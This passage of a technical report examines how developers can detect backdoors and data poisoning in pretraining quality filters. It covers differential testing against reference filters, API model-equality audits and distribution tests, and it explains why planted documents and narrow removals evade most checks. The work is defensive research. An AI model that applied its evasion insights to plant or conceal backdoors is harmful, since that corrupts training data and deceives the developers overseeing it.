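The larger losses cast doubt on the claim that nobody could detect the backdoor. The proof compares each backdoored model with a copy that contains only the noise, and those copies lost at most 0.2 points. On one dataset, the noisy copies of ResNet-18 averaged 86.8% accuracy and the backdoored versions 78.3%, so measuring accuracy would be enough to tell most of them apart. This shows that the guarantee can fail at practical sizes, but it doesn't disprove the theorem, which describes what happens as layers become very wide.

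A developer with an earlier version of a data filter would probably notice a loss like that. With FineWeb-Edu's 50,000 validation pages and accuracy of around 80%, the difference between two versions typically has a standard error of at most about 0.25 points, which is small enough to detect a loss of 1.4 points but not one of 0.2. A 0.2-point loss would still mean at least 20 million extra mistakes across the running example's 10 billion documents, and a comparison with a reference filter might reveal them.

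Someone who downloads a filter with no earlier version has no baseline for detecting a drop in accuracy. Further training can also hide the drop. In one of Choudhary and colleagues' backdoored networks, one pass over a small set of clean images raised accuracy from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the original 80.2%. The backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time after 20 passes.

It is an open question whether the result carries over to text. The image trigger changes many pixels slightly, and text doesn't allow such small changes. But someone planting a document can write all of it, which gives them more freedom than altering an existing image.

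A filter like FineWeb-Edu's, which puts a linear layer on top of an embedding model, has roughly the right structure for this kind of backdoor, but its developer has a simple defence. A linear regression normally has one best solution, so refitting it to the same labels and embeddings should give almost the same weights, and unexplained noise would stand out. Under the theorem, nobody can efficiently tell noise with a backdoor from noise alone, but the developer doesn't need to, because they can reject a filter with either.

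### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing backdoors without looking for them. In its simplest method, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through the input of interest, runs the suspect model on them, and extrapolates from their scores to estimate the input's score, without relying on the model's own answer for that input. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median, which limits the effect of any wrong scores. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input, and the model scores most of those correctly.

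This method works only if the true scores are close to a linear function and the inputs are spread evenly over a suitable region. Other versions allow polynomials and some yes-or-no functions. Extending the line also magnifies errors, so with inputs of 384 numbers, guaranteeing a score to within 0.1 requires the suspect model to be accurate to within 0.1 / (20 × 384), or about 0.000013, on nearly all inputs.

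Text filters are far less accurate than that, and a document's quality isn't a linear function of its words. Applying the method to embeddings would clean only the regression, which the investigator can already check by refitting. A backdoor in the embedding model would already have corrupted the method's inputs.

Training a new model always removes the old one's backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues want a method that takes much less compute. Retraining a data filter takes little compute. Regrading FineWeb-Edu's 460,000 pages with a 70-billion-parameter model, at 1,000 tokens each, would take about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than half of one typical ablation run. Fitting the classifier takes far less. Rescoring the running example's 10 billion documents with the new filter would take more, about 4,000 GPU-hours at the rate estimated in *Ultra-FineWeb*.

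Retraining removes tampering only from the parts it replaces. Since a backdoor in a downloaded model can survive fine-tuning, a cautious developer would use new labels and an embedding model from a different source. The developer should also generate the random numbers for training, since the trainer in the 2022 full-access constructions tampers only with those.

The new filter will disagree with the old one on many documents even if nobody tampered with either, so the disagreement won't show whether anyone had altered the old filter. The developer will also have to repeat the ablations.

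Fine-tuning the suspect filter on clean data takes fewer resources but is unreliable. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiments, it cut one backdoor's success rate from 80% to 3% but left others above 99%. Replacing or repairing the filter also doesn't help a language model that has already trained on documents the old filter selected.

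## Comparing the filter's decisions with those of a trusted reference

Developers hold every document their filter scores, which gives them a large advantage over anyone who tampers with it. Tampering can only remove documents that are in the crawl, and planted documents have no effect until they are in it too. An investigator can therefore score the whole crawl with a reference filter and study the documents on which the two filters disagree, without having to guess the target. This works even against a backdoor that nobody could find by inspecting the filter, because the planted documents contain its trigger.

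For the running example, rescoring takes about 4,000 GPU-hours with a neural-network filter, or about 670 hours with fastText on one machine with 80 processors. It is possible only if the developer kept the raw crawl, including pages that earlier steps removed. The comparison can't cover pages the crawler never fetched. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) estimates that one Common Crawl snapshot missed about 58 million good pages whose addresses the crawler already knew.

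The difficulty is that untampered filters disagree too, often on far more documents than the tampering affects.

### Where the method comes from

Software engineers call this kind of comparison differential testing. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes its use on C compilers at the computer maker Digital. The hardest part of testing a complex program is knowing what the correct output should be. McKeeman avoided this problem by giving the same randomly generated program to several compilers. If one compiler's result differed from the others, it might have a bug.

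A difference didn't always mean a bug, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. For each difference, McKeeman's system rebuilt the test program with extra checks and discarded the program if it broke the standard's rules. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, reports that engineers at Google use a similar method to compare two versions of a program on the same input.

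The idea of using a trusted second program to expose sabotage also comes from work on compilers. A sabotaged compiler can insert malicious code into the programs it builds, including new versions of itself, so reading its source code does not expose the sabotage. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a defence. In the simplest case, the defender compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the final output is bit-for-bit identical to the suspect compiler, the suspect compiler matches its source code.

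An attacker would have to sabotage both compilers to escape detection, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack. The second compiler can contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this particular job. However, a match doesn't show that the source code is harmless. A comparison of two filters has the same limit, since it can only expose tampering in the parts they don't share.

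### A copy of the official filter

The closest possible reference is a copy of the official filter, running on a separate machine with a clean copy of the surrounding code. Comparing decisions with this copy can reveal a swapped or altered filter on the production machines, or a changed threshold. It also tests the code that uses the filter's files. Comparing checksums, which Banerjee and Aarne recommend for deployed models, takes much less computing but covers only the files checked.

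Honest disagreement should be close to zero here, but different hardware rounds numbers differently, and a tiny change in score can push a document across the threshold. When two filters' scores differ only slightly, the share of documents on which they disagree is approximately

f(t) × E|D|,

where f(t) is the density of scores at the threshold and E|D| is the average gap between the two scores. If scores follow a bell curve and the filter keeps the top 10%, f(t) is about 0.18 per standard deviation. An average gap of a hundred-thousandth of a standard deviation would then change the decision on about 18,000 of the 10 billion documents, which is more than the removal tampering does. But those documents would all have two nearly identical scores. The investigator can set them aside and look at any document whose scores differ by more than rounding could explain.

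Comparing a filter with the official copy cannot reveal tampering that is also in the official copy. If someone altered the labels, the training or a downloaded embedding model, both versions would contain the change and agree on every document.

### Checking a labelling model behind an API

Some developers can't compare files because another company runs part of the system. For example, a developer might pay a provider to grade pages with an open model through an API, which returns text without giving access to the model. The provider could be running something other than that open model.

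Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then asks whether the two sets of answers could have come from one distribution. The test statistic is

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)],

where p and p′ are answers from the trusted copy, q and q′ are answers from the API, and k measures how similar two answers are. It is zero when answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source. The measure of similarity that worked best was simply the number of positions at which two answers had the same token.

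With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark. Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. When a model had undergone ordinary fine-tuning on computer code, the test could also detect the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages, which suggests that careless changes to a model affect its behavior well beyond their target.

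A difference from the reference doesn't show bad intent, because honest providers use different settings. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that ranks each API answer among many answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. *API-TAIL* (2026) adjusted versions of this test and of Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate the settings honest providers choose. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test could detect a provider that sent 10% of requests to a different model.

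*API-TAIL*'s own method estimates the provider's overall temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, and then counts answers that are still too surprising for the claimed model. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. It never detected 10% substitution in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

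These tests are designed to detect much broader changes than the tampering in the running example. If a labelling model misgraded only the 20,000 documents on one subject, an audit of 200 random pages would include one of them about once in 2,500 audits. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao and colleagues' test on unofficial resellers of model access, cautions that a pass applies only to the samples tested and doesn't certify the service. A developer who can run the open model should instead use it to regrade the pages and compare the grades.

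### A filter retrained from audited labels

To find tampering in the official filter, the investigator needs a reference with a different history. They can check the labels, fit a new classifier to them on a clean machine, and compare its decisions with the official filter's. This comparison can expose altered classifier weights, as well as altered labels if the investigator corrected them before fitting the new classifier.

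The audit should check which pages are in the labelled set as well as their grades. A random sample of 460,000 pages, the number used for FineWeb-Edu, would contain about one page on the running example's targeted subject. If the labelled set contained hundreds, that would need an explanation.

Two classifiers trained in the same way can still make different decisions. Researchers call this prediction churn. For classifiers A and B and n documents, it is

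C(A, B) = (number of documents on which A and B decide differently) / n,

which is the same quantity as honest disagreement when neither classifier is altered. Churn can be high even when accuracy hardly changes. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of one classifier with 90% accuracy and another with 91%. They might disagree on 1% of cases, if the second only corrects the first's mistakes, or on as many as 19%, if they never make the same mistake.

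*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) shows that churn can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. Churn is zero if the training process is deterministic and the data stay the same. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) points out that random starting weights and the order of the training examples are enough to cause churn even on identical data.

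Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained ten small neural networks on each of nine chemistry datasets, using a new random resample of the training data for each network. On average, two networks for the same dataset differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules.

Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for a data filter. The chemistry figures are probably too high, because those networks had at most 4,658 training examples and many more adjustable weights than a linear regression. A rough calculation for FineWeb-Edu's design gives a lower figure. Its regression has 768 weights and 410,000 training pages, so the scores from two versions fitted to separate samples should typically differ by

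√(2 × 768 / 410,000) = 0.061

times the size of the regression's usual error. If that error is about as large as the spread of the scores, the average gap is 0.049 standard deviations, and the formula for small gaps gives an honest disagreement of 0.9%. The running example assumes 1%, or 100 million documents.

If several references use the same embedding model, the investigator can calculate each document's embedding once and apply all the regressions to it, so running ten references takes little more computing than running one. But none of them can reveal tampering in that embedding model.

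### An independently built filter

A reference filter with its own labels, training documents and embedding model can expose tampering in any of those parts of the filter being checked. Public filters are free to download, and building a new one need not be hard. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports training the DCLM filter with fastText's default settings, except for adding two-word phrases. Most of the experiments concerned which documents to use as examples of good text. Emami Gohari and colleagues trained a fastText filter on 400,000 documents.

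The drawback is that independently built filters disagree on many documents. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compares the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters on one Common Crawl snapshot. Of the 11.4 million documents that at least one filter rated as high quality, both chose only 10.1%. FineWeb-Edu's filter alone chose 35.4%, and DCLM's alone chose 54.4%.

If two filters each kept a tenth of the running example's documents and overlapped this little, they would disagree on about 16% of the crawl, or 1.6 billion documents. Two filters that each kept a random tenth would disagree on 18%. By this measure, the two public filters agree only slightly more than they would by chance.

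Other pairs agree better. In *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a quality classifier and a perplexity-based filter agreed closely about which documents were high or low quality. Ostendorff compared several filters with GneissWeb's filter by checking whether they favoured the same websites. The rank correlation was about 0.53 for two of the Nemotron-CC classifiers, 0.29 for a fastText imitation of FineWeb-Edu's filter and −0.06 for DCLM's. An investigator who can choose among independent references should first measure how well each agrees with an earlier trusted version of the filter.

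### Finding the removed documents

Suppose the reference is a retrained filter with 1% honest disagreement. The list of disagreements contains about 100 million documents, of which 15,000 are there because of the removal tampering. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of those 15,000, a random sample has to contain

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00015) ≈ 20,000

documents. At a minute each, reading them would take one person about eight weeks. Even then, the reviewer would probably not recognise a single wrongly dropped page as evidence of tampering.

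Dividing the crawl into slices makes the same tampering obvious. In the slice of 20,000 documents on the targeted subject, the investigator should expect about 200 disagreements between an unaltered filter and the reference. The altered filter drops the whole slice, while the reference keeps about 15,000 of those documents, so there are about 15,000 disagreements.

The slice doesn't have to match the target exactly.

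| Slice containing the target | Documents | Disagreements expected from an honest filter | Disagreements with the altered filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The targeted subject | 20,000 | 200 | about 15,000 |
| A narrow field | 1 million | 10,000 | about 25,000 |
| A broad topic | 100 million | 1 million | about 1,015,000 |
| The whole crawl | 10 billion | 100 million | about 100,015,000 |

A slice of a million documents is still narrow enough to reveal the tampering, which more than doubles the number of disagreements between the filter and the reference. Ten probe documents from such a slice would usually have missed the target. In a slice of 100 million, the tampering adds only 1.5% more disagreements, and the normal rate of disagreement surely varies more than that from topic to topic.

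Assuming a uniform disagreement rate of 1% is a simplification. If an honest filter keeps three-quarters of the documents on a subject, instead of a tenth, more of them are probably near its threshold, so it may well disagree with the reference on several per cent of them. Even if that rate were 20%, the investigator would expect 4,000 disagreements in the targeted slice but find 15,000.

Comparing against an independent reference takes more care, because tampering can reduce the total number of disagreements. Suppose the honest filter keeps 75% of the 20,000 documents, an independent reference keeps 30%, and their choices are unrelated. They disagree on 12,000 documents. If the altered filter drops everything, it disagrees with the reference on only 6,000. The investigator can still detect the change by counting the two kinds of disagreement separately, since the number of documents that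 the reference keeps and the suspect filter drops rises from 1,500 to 6,000. A reference that keeps almost nothing on the subject can't reveal the removal.

### Finding the planted documents

The 250 planted documents are much harder to find by subject. If they are scattered across 10,000 slices of a million documents each, no slice is likely to contain more than one or two. Even if they all fell into one slice, they would raise its disagreements from 10,000 to 10,250. That is 2.5 standard deviations above the expected number, and about 60 of the 10,000 slices would exceed 10,250 by chance.

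The planted documents stand out only when the investigator groups documents by something they share, such as a source or a phrase. Among 250 documents that contain a particular phrase, the investigator should expect two or three disagreements, so 250 would be suspicious. If 10,000 ordinary documents also used the phrase, the planted documents would still be detectable, because the group would have about 350 disagreements instead of about 100.

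The investigator doesn't have to know the phrase beforehand. They can list the documents that the suspect filter keeps and the reference drops, then look for phrases, websites, authors and links that are unusually common in them. With 1% honest disagreement, an ordinary document has about a 0.5% chance of being on this list. If the investigator checked a trillion phrases that each appeared in six documents, and the documents were independent, they should expect only about 0.02 phrases to have all six documents on the list by chance.

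As with probe documents, pages from one site aren't independent. Ostendorff scored three million pages from 533,000 websites with ten filters and found that differences between websites accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in scores. If two filters disagree about one site's layout, they may disagree about all its pages, and every phrase in its menus and footers will look suspicious. Counting each site once removes most of these false alarms. The investigator should then look at individual sites, in case all the planted documents came from one.

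A language model can learn a trigger only if it recurs in the training data, so documents planted for a backdoor must share some feature. That feature might be a style or an idea, which counting phrases would miss. Grouping documents by the similarity of their embeddings might reveal it, but nobody seems to have tested this on planted documents in a full crawl.

### Forming slices and allowing for many tests

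The grid used to choose probe documents can also supply the slices. The slices should overlap, because tampering aimed at one politician might not show up if documents are divided only by newspaper. The investigator should choose the main slices before seeing the disagreements. If searching the disagreements then turns up another pattern, the investigator should check it on a part of the crawl that the search didn't use.

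Testing many slices adds little difficulty. Suppose there are 500,000 slices of 20,000 documents each. To limit the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, the simplest correction flags a slice only if its number of disagreements would occur by chance at most once in 10 million tests. That threshold is about 273 disagreements, or 5.2 standard deviations above the expected 200. If each site supplies five pages and half the variation is between sites, the variance triples and the threshold rises to about 327. Both thresholds are far below the 15,000 disagreements that the altered filter produces.

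A bigger problem is that the normal rate of disagreement differs between slices, and language is an extreme case. In Ostendorff's data, DCLM's filter gave non-English websites a median quality score of 0.29 and English ones 0.0005, while a Nemotron-CC filter gave English sites the higher median, 0.49 against 0.37. Comparing these two filters would flag most non-English slices although nobody had altered either filter. An investigator should compare slices within one language.

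Several retrained references give a better baseline because they show how often untampered filters disagree in each slice. Prastalo and Jablonka's method of training ten models gives 45 pairs to compare. The investigator can check whether the suspect filter disagrees with the references much more than the references disagree with each other. The size of this excess matters more than the suspect filter's rank, which is weak evidence alone because an untampered filter would have the most disagreements of the 11 in about one slice in 11.

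The same references can shorten the list of disagreements. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked molecules by how much their predictions changed after one extra retraining. The top 30% included 58% to 100% of the molecules whose predicted class changed. If data filters behave similarly, setting aside the documents on which the references disagree among themselves would remove much of the disagreement that isn't caused by tampering. It would also set aside documents near the threshold that the filter removed, so the investigator should count the disagreements in each slice before and after this step.

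### Judging the disagreements

A slice with far too many disagreements may have an innocent explanation, such as a label that the audit corrected or a site that changed its layout. To find the cause, the investigator can adapt a method from McKeeman, who reduced each failing program to the shortest version that still made the compilers differ. The investigator deletes sentences from a document until the two filters agree, then restores the last one deleted. If the same name or phrase triggers the disagreement on many pages, the filter is probably reacting to it.

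A further test is to swap the name for a similar one, as with probe documents. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the slice without knowing which filter kept which pages, because they may find a filter's decisions suspicious if they know it is under suspicion.

Comparing a document's two scores also helps detect tampering. Without tampering, scores from closely related filters usually differ only slightly, so retraining is unlikely to explain a document's fall from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom. A small fall doesn't rule out tampering, because an attacker could design it to move documents only just across the threshold.

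Disagreements between the two filters identify which documents to examine, and the developer can restore or remove those documents while the investigation continues. A disagreement alone doesn't show which filter is at fault, because the reference may have been altered or may be the worse filter.

### Faults that the filters share

A reference can't expose a fault it shares with the suspect filter. Two of *Nemotron-CC*'s three classifiers reuse FineWeb-Edu's embedding model, so comparing them with FineWeb-Edu's filter wouldn't reveal a hidden change in that model. The third is DCLM's public filter, which Emami Gohari and colleagues also used in GneissWeb.

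Filters that look completely different can share a fault through their training labels. If one open model grades the pages for both a fastText filter and a neural-network filter, both learn its mistakes. The choice of pages to label can also depend on an earlier filter. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes selecting pages partly by their score from a previous internal classifier. This is a sensible way to cover the whole range of quality, but if the old classifier gave pages on some subject very strange scores, the new one might be trained on too few of them.

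Accidental faults can spread in the same way. Nait Saada and colleagues found that a filter trained with OpenOrca, a set of instructions and answers, as its good set favored short documents. The bias persisted after they removed the shortest examples from the good set, and disappeared only when they also matched the lengths of the ordinary web pages used in training. If two teams used this good set without noticing the problem, both of their filters would reject long documents.

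Using both a retrained filter and an independent one is better than looking for a compromise between them. A retrained filter rarely disagrees with the suspect filter for reasons other than tampering, so it can reveal precise changes to the classifier, but it shares many components with the suspect filter. An independent filter shares few, so it can reveal large removals caused by a component the other two share, though its disagreements unrelated to tampering can hide small changes.

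The developer can also test the labels and the embedding model separately by replacing one and keeping the other. If a strange slice appears only when one part changes, that part is the likely source.

### Voting among several filters

A developer can have several filters vote instead of trusting one reference. Banerjee and Aarne make the related suggestion that governments could buy AI systems from several developers and use them to check each other's work. How much protection voting gives depends on how the developer combines the votes.

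*Nemotron-CC* gives each document the highest of its three classifiers' scores to find more good text. This raised the share of tokens rated high quality to 25%, from 9–14% for the individual classifiers, and models trained on the result had a slightly higher benchmark average. Under this rule, one altered filter can admit any document, but it can't remove one that another filter rates highly. If every filter must approve a document, one altered filter can remove anything but can't admit a document alone.

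A majority vote of three filters is the natural compromise. In the running example, if the other two filters are retrained references with 1% honest disagreement, both keep about 14,900 of the 15,000 targeted documents, so the altered filter's vote hardly matters. The 250 planted documents get only one vote each, so the majority rejects them. Averaging also makes decisions more stable. In Prastalo and Jablonka's experiments, combining models trained on different resamples reduced churn by 40% to 54%.

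But three such similar filters probably share a component. If each filter independently has a 1% chance of carrying the same tampering, the chance that at least two carry it and can outvote the third is about 0.03%. If two of the filters use the same embedding model, and that model has a 1% chance of being altered, the chance rises to at least 1%.

Voting among very different filters protects less against removal than it seems to. Suppose there are 20,000 documents on a subject. The honest filter keeps 75% of them, two other filters each keep 30%, and the three filters' choices are independent. A majority vote keeps about 8,100 documents. If someone alters the first filter to drop every document on the subject, a document needs the votes of both other filters, and only about 1,800 are kept. Altering one filter has removed more than three-quarters of what the vote would have kept. Voting therefore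 can't replace comparing individual decisions, and the developer should record each filter's votes so that an investigator can compare them.

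## Looking for anomalies in the distribution of scores

Comparing a filter with a reference requires scoring the crawl twice. Scoring it once still gives the developer 10 billion quality scores, which take almost no computation to summarise. The simplest summary is the share of documents kept. A histogram, which counts the documents at each score, gives more detail. The developer can calculate both for every new crawl and look for changes.

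The share of documents kept is nearly useless for detecting narrow tampering. In the removal case, it falls from 10% to 9.99985%. If each page had an independent 10% chance of acceptance, random variation in which pages the crawler fetched would typically shift the share by 0.0003 percentage points, twice the effect of the tampering. Many developers would see no change at all, because they set the threshold to keep a fixed fraction of the crawl. The next 15,000 documents in the ranking would replace the missing ones.

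### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two whole distributions. Let F_old(t) be the share of documents in the earlier crawl that score t or less, and F_new(t) the same share in the later crawl. The test uses the largest gap between them:

D = max over t of |F_old(t) − F_new(t)|.

If both crawls contain n documents and their scores come from the same distribution, D exceeds 1.358 × √(2/n) only 5% of the time.

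Suppose someone alters the filter between two crawls of 10 billion documents, each with 20,000 on the targeted subject. The tampering changes 20,000 scores, so it can shift the distribution by at most 2 parts in a million. The 5% threshold is about 19 parts in a million, so the tampering would have to affect nearly 200,000 documents to reach it.

Within the slice of 20,000 documents, the same test easily detects the change. Before the tampering, a quarter of these documents scored too low to be kept, and afterwards all of them do, so the gap is about 0.75. The threshold is 1.358 × √(2/20,000), or 0.014. Correcting for half a million slices, as in a comparison with a reference, raises it only to 0.029.

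The 250 planted documents shift the whole distribution by 0.025 parts per million. They would reach the 5% threshold only in a slice of fewer than about 17,000 documents, such as those containing a rare phrase.

The test also requires that the first of the two crawls predate the tampering. Otherwise, both sets of scores contain the fault and D stays small.

### Drift between crawls

The web changes between crawls, but the threshold of 19 parts in a million assumes that it stays the same. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from the 71 Common Crawl snapshots published between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that 24% of pages with a reasonable amount of text now contain text that AI wrote or edited, and that this share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. At the average spacing of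 the snapshots, that is almost 0.9 points from one crawl to the next.

If a filter kept AI-written pages ten percentage points more or less often than other pages, the growth in such pages would shift the distribution by about 0.09% per crawl, which is 46 times the 5% threshold. The test would flag every crawl, whether or not anyone had tampered with the filter.

| Documents compared in each crawl | Shift from removal tampering | Shift from this drift | 5% threshold |
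|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (the targeted subject) | 75% | 0.09% | 1.4% |
| 1 million | 1.5% | 0.09% | 0.19% |
| 100 million | 0.015% | 0.09% | 0.019% |
| 10 billion (the whole crawl) | 0.00015% | 0.09% | 0.0019% |

This kind of drift is not a problem in a narrow slice. AI text is spreading fastest on English-only pages, where its share grows by 10.8 percentage points a year. Even if every newly AI-written page in a slice of 20,000 English documents crossed the filter's threshold, the shift would be about 1.2% per crawl, less than the 1.4% the test requires.

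Other changes are more abrupt. *RedPajama* (2024), which describes an open training dataset, reports far fewer documents in crawls from 2014 to 2016 than in later ones, up to ten times fewer for German. It attributes a sudden drop in unique documents around that time to a change in the list of addresses where Common Crawl's crawler started. The redesign of a single website could cause a similarly abrupt change in a slice made up mostly of that site's pages. A developer who sees a slice shrink or its scores jump should therefore check which sites are in it before suspecting the filter.

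Page length also changes. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of pages with 300 words or more rose from 49% to 54% over the whole period. This change alone would cause a filter biased towards short documents, like the one Nait Saada and colleagues trained on OpenOrca, to keep a slowly falling share of the web.

A developer can remove some drift by holding the mix of languages, page lengths and types of site constant. To do this, they calculate the share of pages kept in each group and always give the groups the same weights. This may not help much with AI text. Visokay and colleagues grouped sites by how well other sites link to them. Between December 2021 and August 2026, the two least-linked groups added 17.1 percentage points to the overall share of AI text. Only 1.4 of those points came from a change in how many pages the groups contained, and the rest came from changes in the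 pages within each group.

Comparing a slice with similar slices in the same crawl deals with this drift better, since AI text is presumably spreading on pages about a company's rivals as well. A developer who has kept last year's crawl can do better still by scoring it again with today's filter and comparing the new scores with the old ones. Drift can't affect this comparison because the documents are identical, but the method is really a comparison with a reference filter, namely last year's version.

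### Higher criticism

Even without drift, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is poor at finding a few unusual items in a large sample. It gives a gap between two distributions the same weight wherever it occurs, even though chance produces the largest gaps in the middle and unusual items stand out more in the tails, where ordinary items are scarce. *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem* (Huang, 2020) shows that, as samples grow, the test has no power when the number of altered items is small compared with √n, where n is the sample size. For 10 billion documents, √n is 100,000, and both cases in the running example involve fewer altered documents than that.

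Statisticians have a better test for this problem. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed it from a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a colleague points out that chance alone should have produced 12.5. Higher criticism makes this comparison at every significance level α up to some limit and takes the largest standardised excess:

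HC = max over α of √n × (share significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

Donoho and Jin analysed a simple model. Ordinary observations follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a small fraction ε follow the same curve moved by μ. They wrote the two quantities as

ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r ln n),

so β measures how rare the altered items are and r how far they have moved. As n grows, the altered items become detectable if r is above a boundary ρ*(β), and no test can detect them if r is below it:

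ρ*(β) = β − 1/2 for 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4,
ρ*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))² for 3/4 < β < 1.

Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary and does not require ε or μ to be known. Looking only at the most extreme observation works equally well when β is at least 3/4, but fails in part of the detectable region when the altered items are more common.

Here is the boundary for the running example, with n = 10 billion.

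| | Removal | Admission |
|---|---|---|
| Altered documents | 20,000 | 250 |
| β | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Boundary ρ*(β) | 0.070 | 0.26 |
| Smallest detectable shift μ, in standard deviations | 1.8 | 3.5 |

Looking for anomalies in the distribution of scores won't find the planted documents. If scores follow a bell curve and the filter keeps the top 10%, its threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The planted documents don't have to average 3.5 to be kept. The altered filter could score them all between 1.3 and 2, a range that also contains about 740 million ordinary documents.

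Removal is closer to the limit of detection. The targeted documents could now have any score below the threshold, even an average one, so their new scores may not stand out. However, they used to score highly, so they leave a gap at the top of the distribution. If the honest filter kept 75% of them, and their scores were as spread out as everyone else's, they averaged about 2.0. The detection boundary of 1.8 applies to missing items as well as added ones, because in both cases the test is whether the distributions with and without the group can be told apart. The group's average was just above that boundary, so its disappearance is detectable in theory.

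In practice, the tampering isn't detectable this way, even with 10 billion documents. The best place to look is about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean. By chance, 4.8 million documents should score above that point, with a standard deviation of 2,200 documents. The tampering removes about 1,800 of them, which is less than one standard deviation of that count. Donoho and Jin warn that samples may have to be enormous near the boundary. In one of their examples, which corresponds to 100,000 documents out of 10 billion shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, the expected signal is 2.29, while chance alone typically produces about 2.50.

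### Why no crawl fits the theory

The calculation also assumes that the developer knows the distribution of ordinary scores exactly. Losing 1,800 of the 4.8 million documents expected above the cut-off changes the count by 0.04%. The count would change by as much if the average score of the whole crawl moved by a ten-thousandth of a standard deviation.

Donoho and Jin prove similar results for distributions other than the bell curve, and *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) derives a boundary for a much broader family of mixtures. According to the review *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), the spread of the altered scores matters as well as their average. But *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) emphasises that this earlier work commonly requires knowing the ordinary distribution. Nobody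 can write down the true distribution of a filter's scores on the web.

Huang removes that requirement by comparing a sample with a control. This version of higher criticism reaches the same boundary for bell curves and related shapes. For a data filter, the control would be an earlier crawl. The proof assumes that ordinary items in both samples come from the same distribution, but drift between crawls changes that distribution by far more than one part in ten thousand.

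Higher criticism may be more useful on slices than on documents. Donoho and Jin suggest using it, for example, to detect a biological attack early, when a few places report slightly more of some symptom but none reports an alarming number. The equivalent here is tampering spread thinly over many subjects. They simulated a million tests, 1,000 of which had shifted by about two standard deviations. If each test were a slice, a correction that controls false alarms one slice at a time would flag an average of only 0.5 of the 1,000 altered slices. But about 305 slices would exceed 3.5 standard deviations, when chance should produce 233, an excess of 4.7 standard deviations. This would show that something was wrong without identifying the altered slices. The idea is untested for data filters, and it depends on removing drift from the slices first.

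### Bunching at the threshold

Some anomalies are visible within a single crawl, so drift matters less in detecting them. The following checks, for bunched scores and for score gaps between similar documents, are inferences from how filters work. No published work appears to have tested either check on a tampered data filter.

An attacker who wants to change each score as little as possible would move the targeted documents only just below the threshold, where they would pile up. Economists look for the same pattern in incomes just below a tax threshold. The histogram of scores should be smooth over a short range, so a developer can estimate the normal number of documents in a narrow band from the bands on either side.

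In the running example, a band one-thousandth of a standard deviation wide just below the threshold normally contains about 1.75 million documents, with chance variation of about 1,300. An extra 15,000 documents in that band would be obvious. If they were spread over a band a hundred times wider, the excess would be only about as large as the chance variation in that band's count. The 250 planted documents just above the threshold would be undetectable even in a band as narrow as the first.

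Examining slices separately helps here too. On the targeted subject, a band just below the threshold and a tenth of a standard deviation wide would normally contain about 640 documents, so an extra 15,000 would be obvious. However, the fall in the share of documents kept would already have revealed the tampering.

Scores often bunch for innocent reasons. Thousands of pages built from one template can have nearly identical scores, and FineWeb-Edu's filter rounds its scores to whole numbers, so a developer has to examine the unrounded ones. *Olmo 3* treats 24 topics separately, so a developer has to check the cut-offs for each. However, resetting the threshold for each crawl makes tight bunching harder to arrange, because nobody knows exactly where the threshold will be until the filter has scored the documents.

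### Similar documents with different scores

Two copies of a news agency story that differ by one sentence should have nearly the same score. If one copy scores near the top and the other near the bottom, the filter is probably reacting to that sentence. The web contains many such pairs. Deduplication for *Olmo 3* discarded about 29 billion documents, many of them presumably near-copies of pages that remained. Because deduplication came before quality scoring, a developer would have to score the discarded copies separately. Scoring them with fastText would take about 2,000 hours on a machine with 80 processors.

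The check could reveal tampering that depends on a phrase or a source. It would be less effective against tampering aimed at a subject, because every copy of a story shares the same subject and their scores would all drop together. The copies also have to match in style, since Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that a Wikipedia-style rewrite alone can raise a page's score above the threshold.

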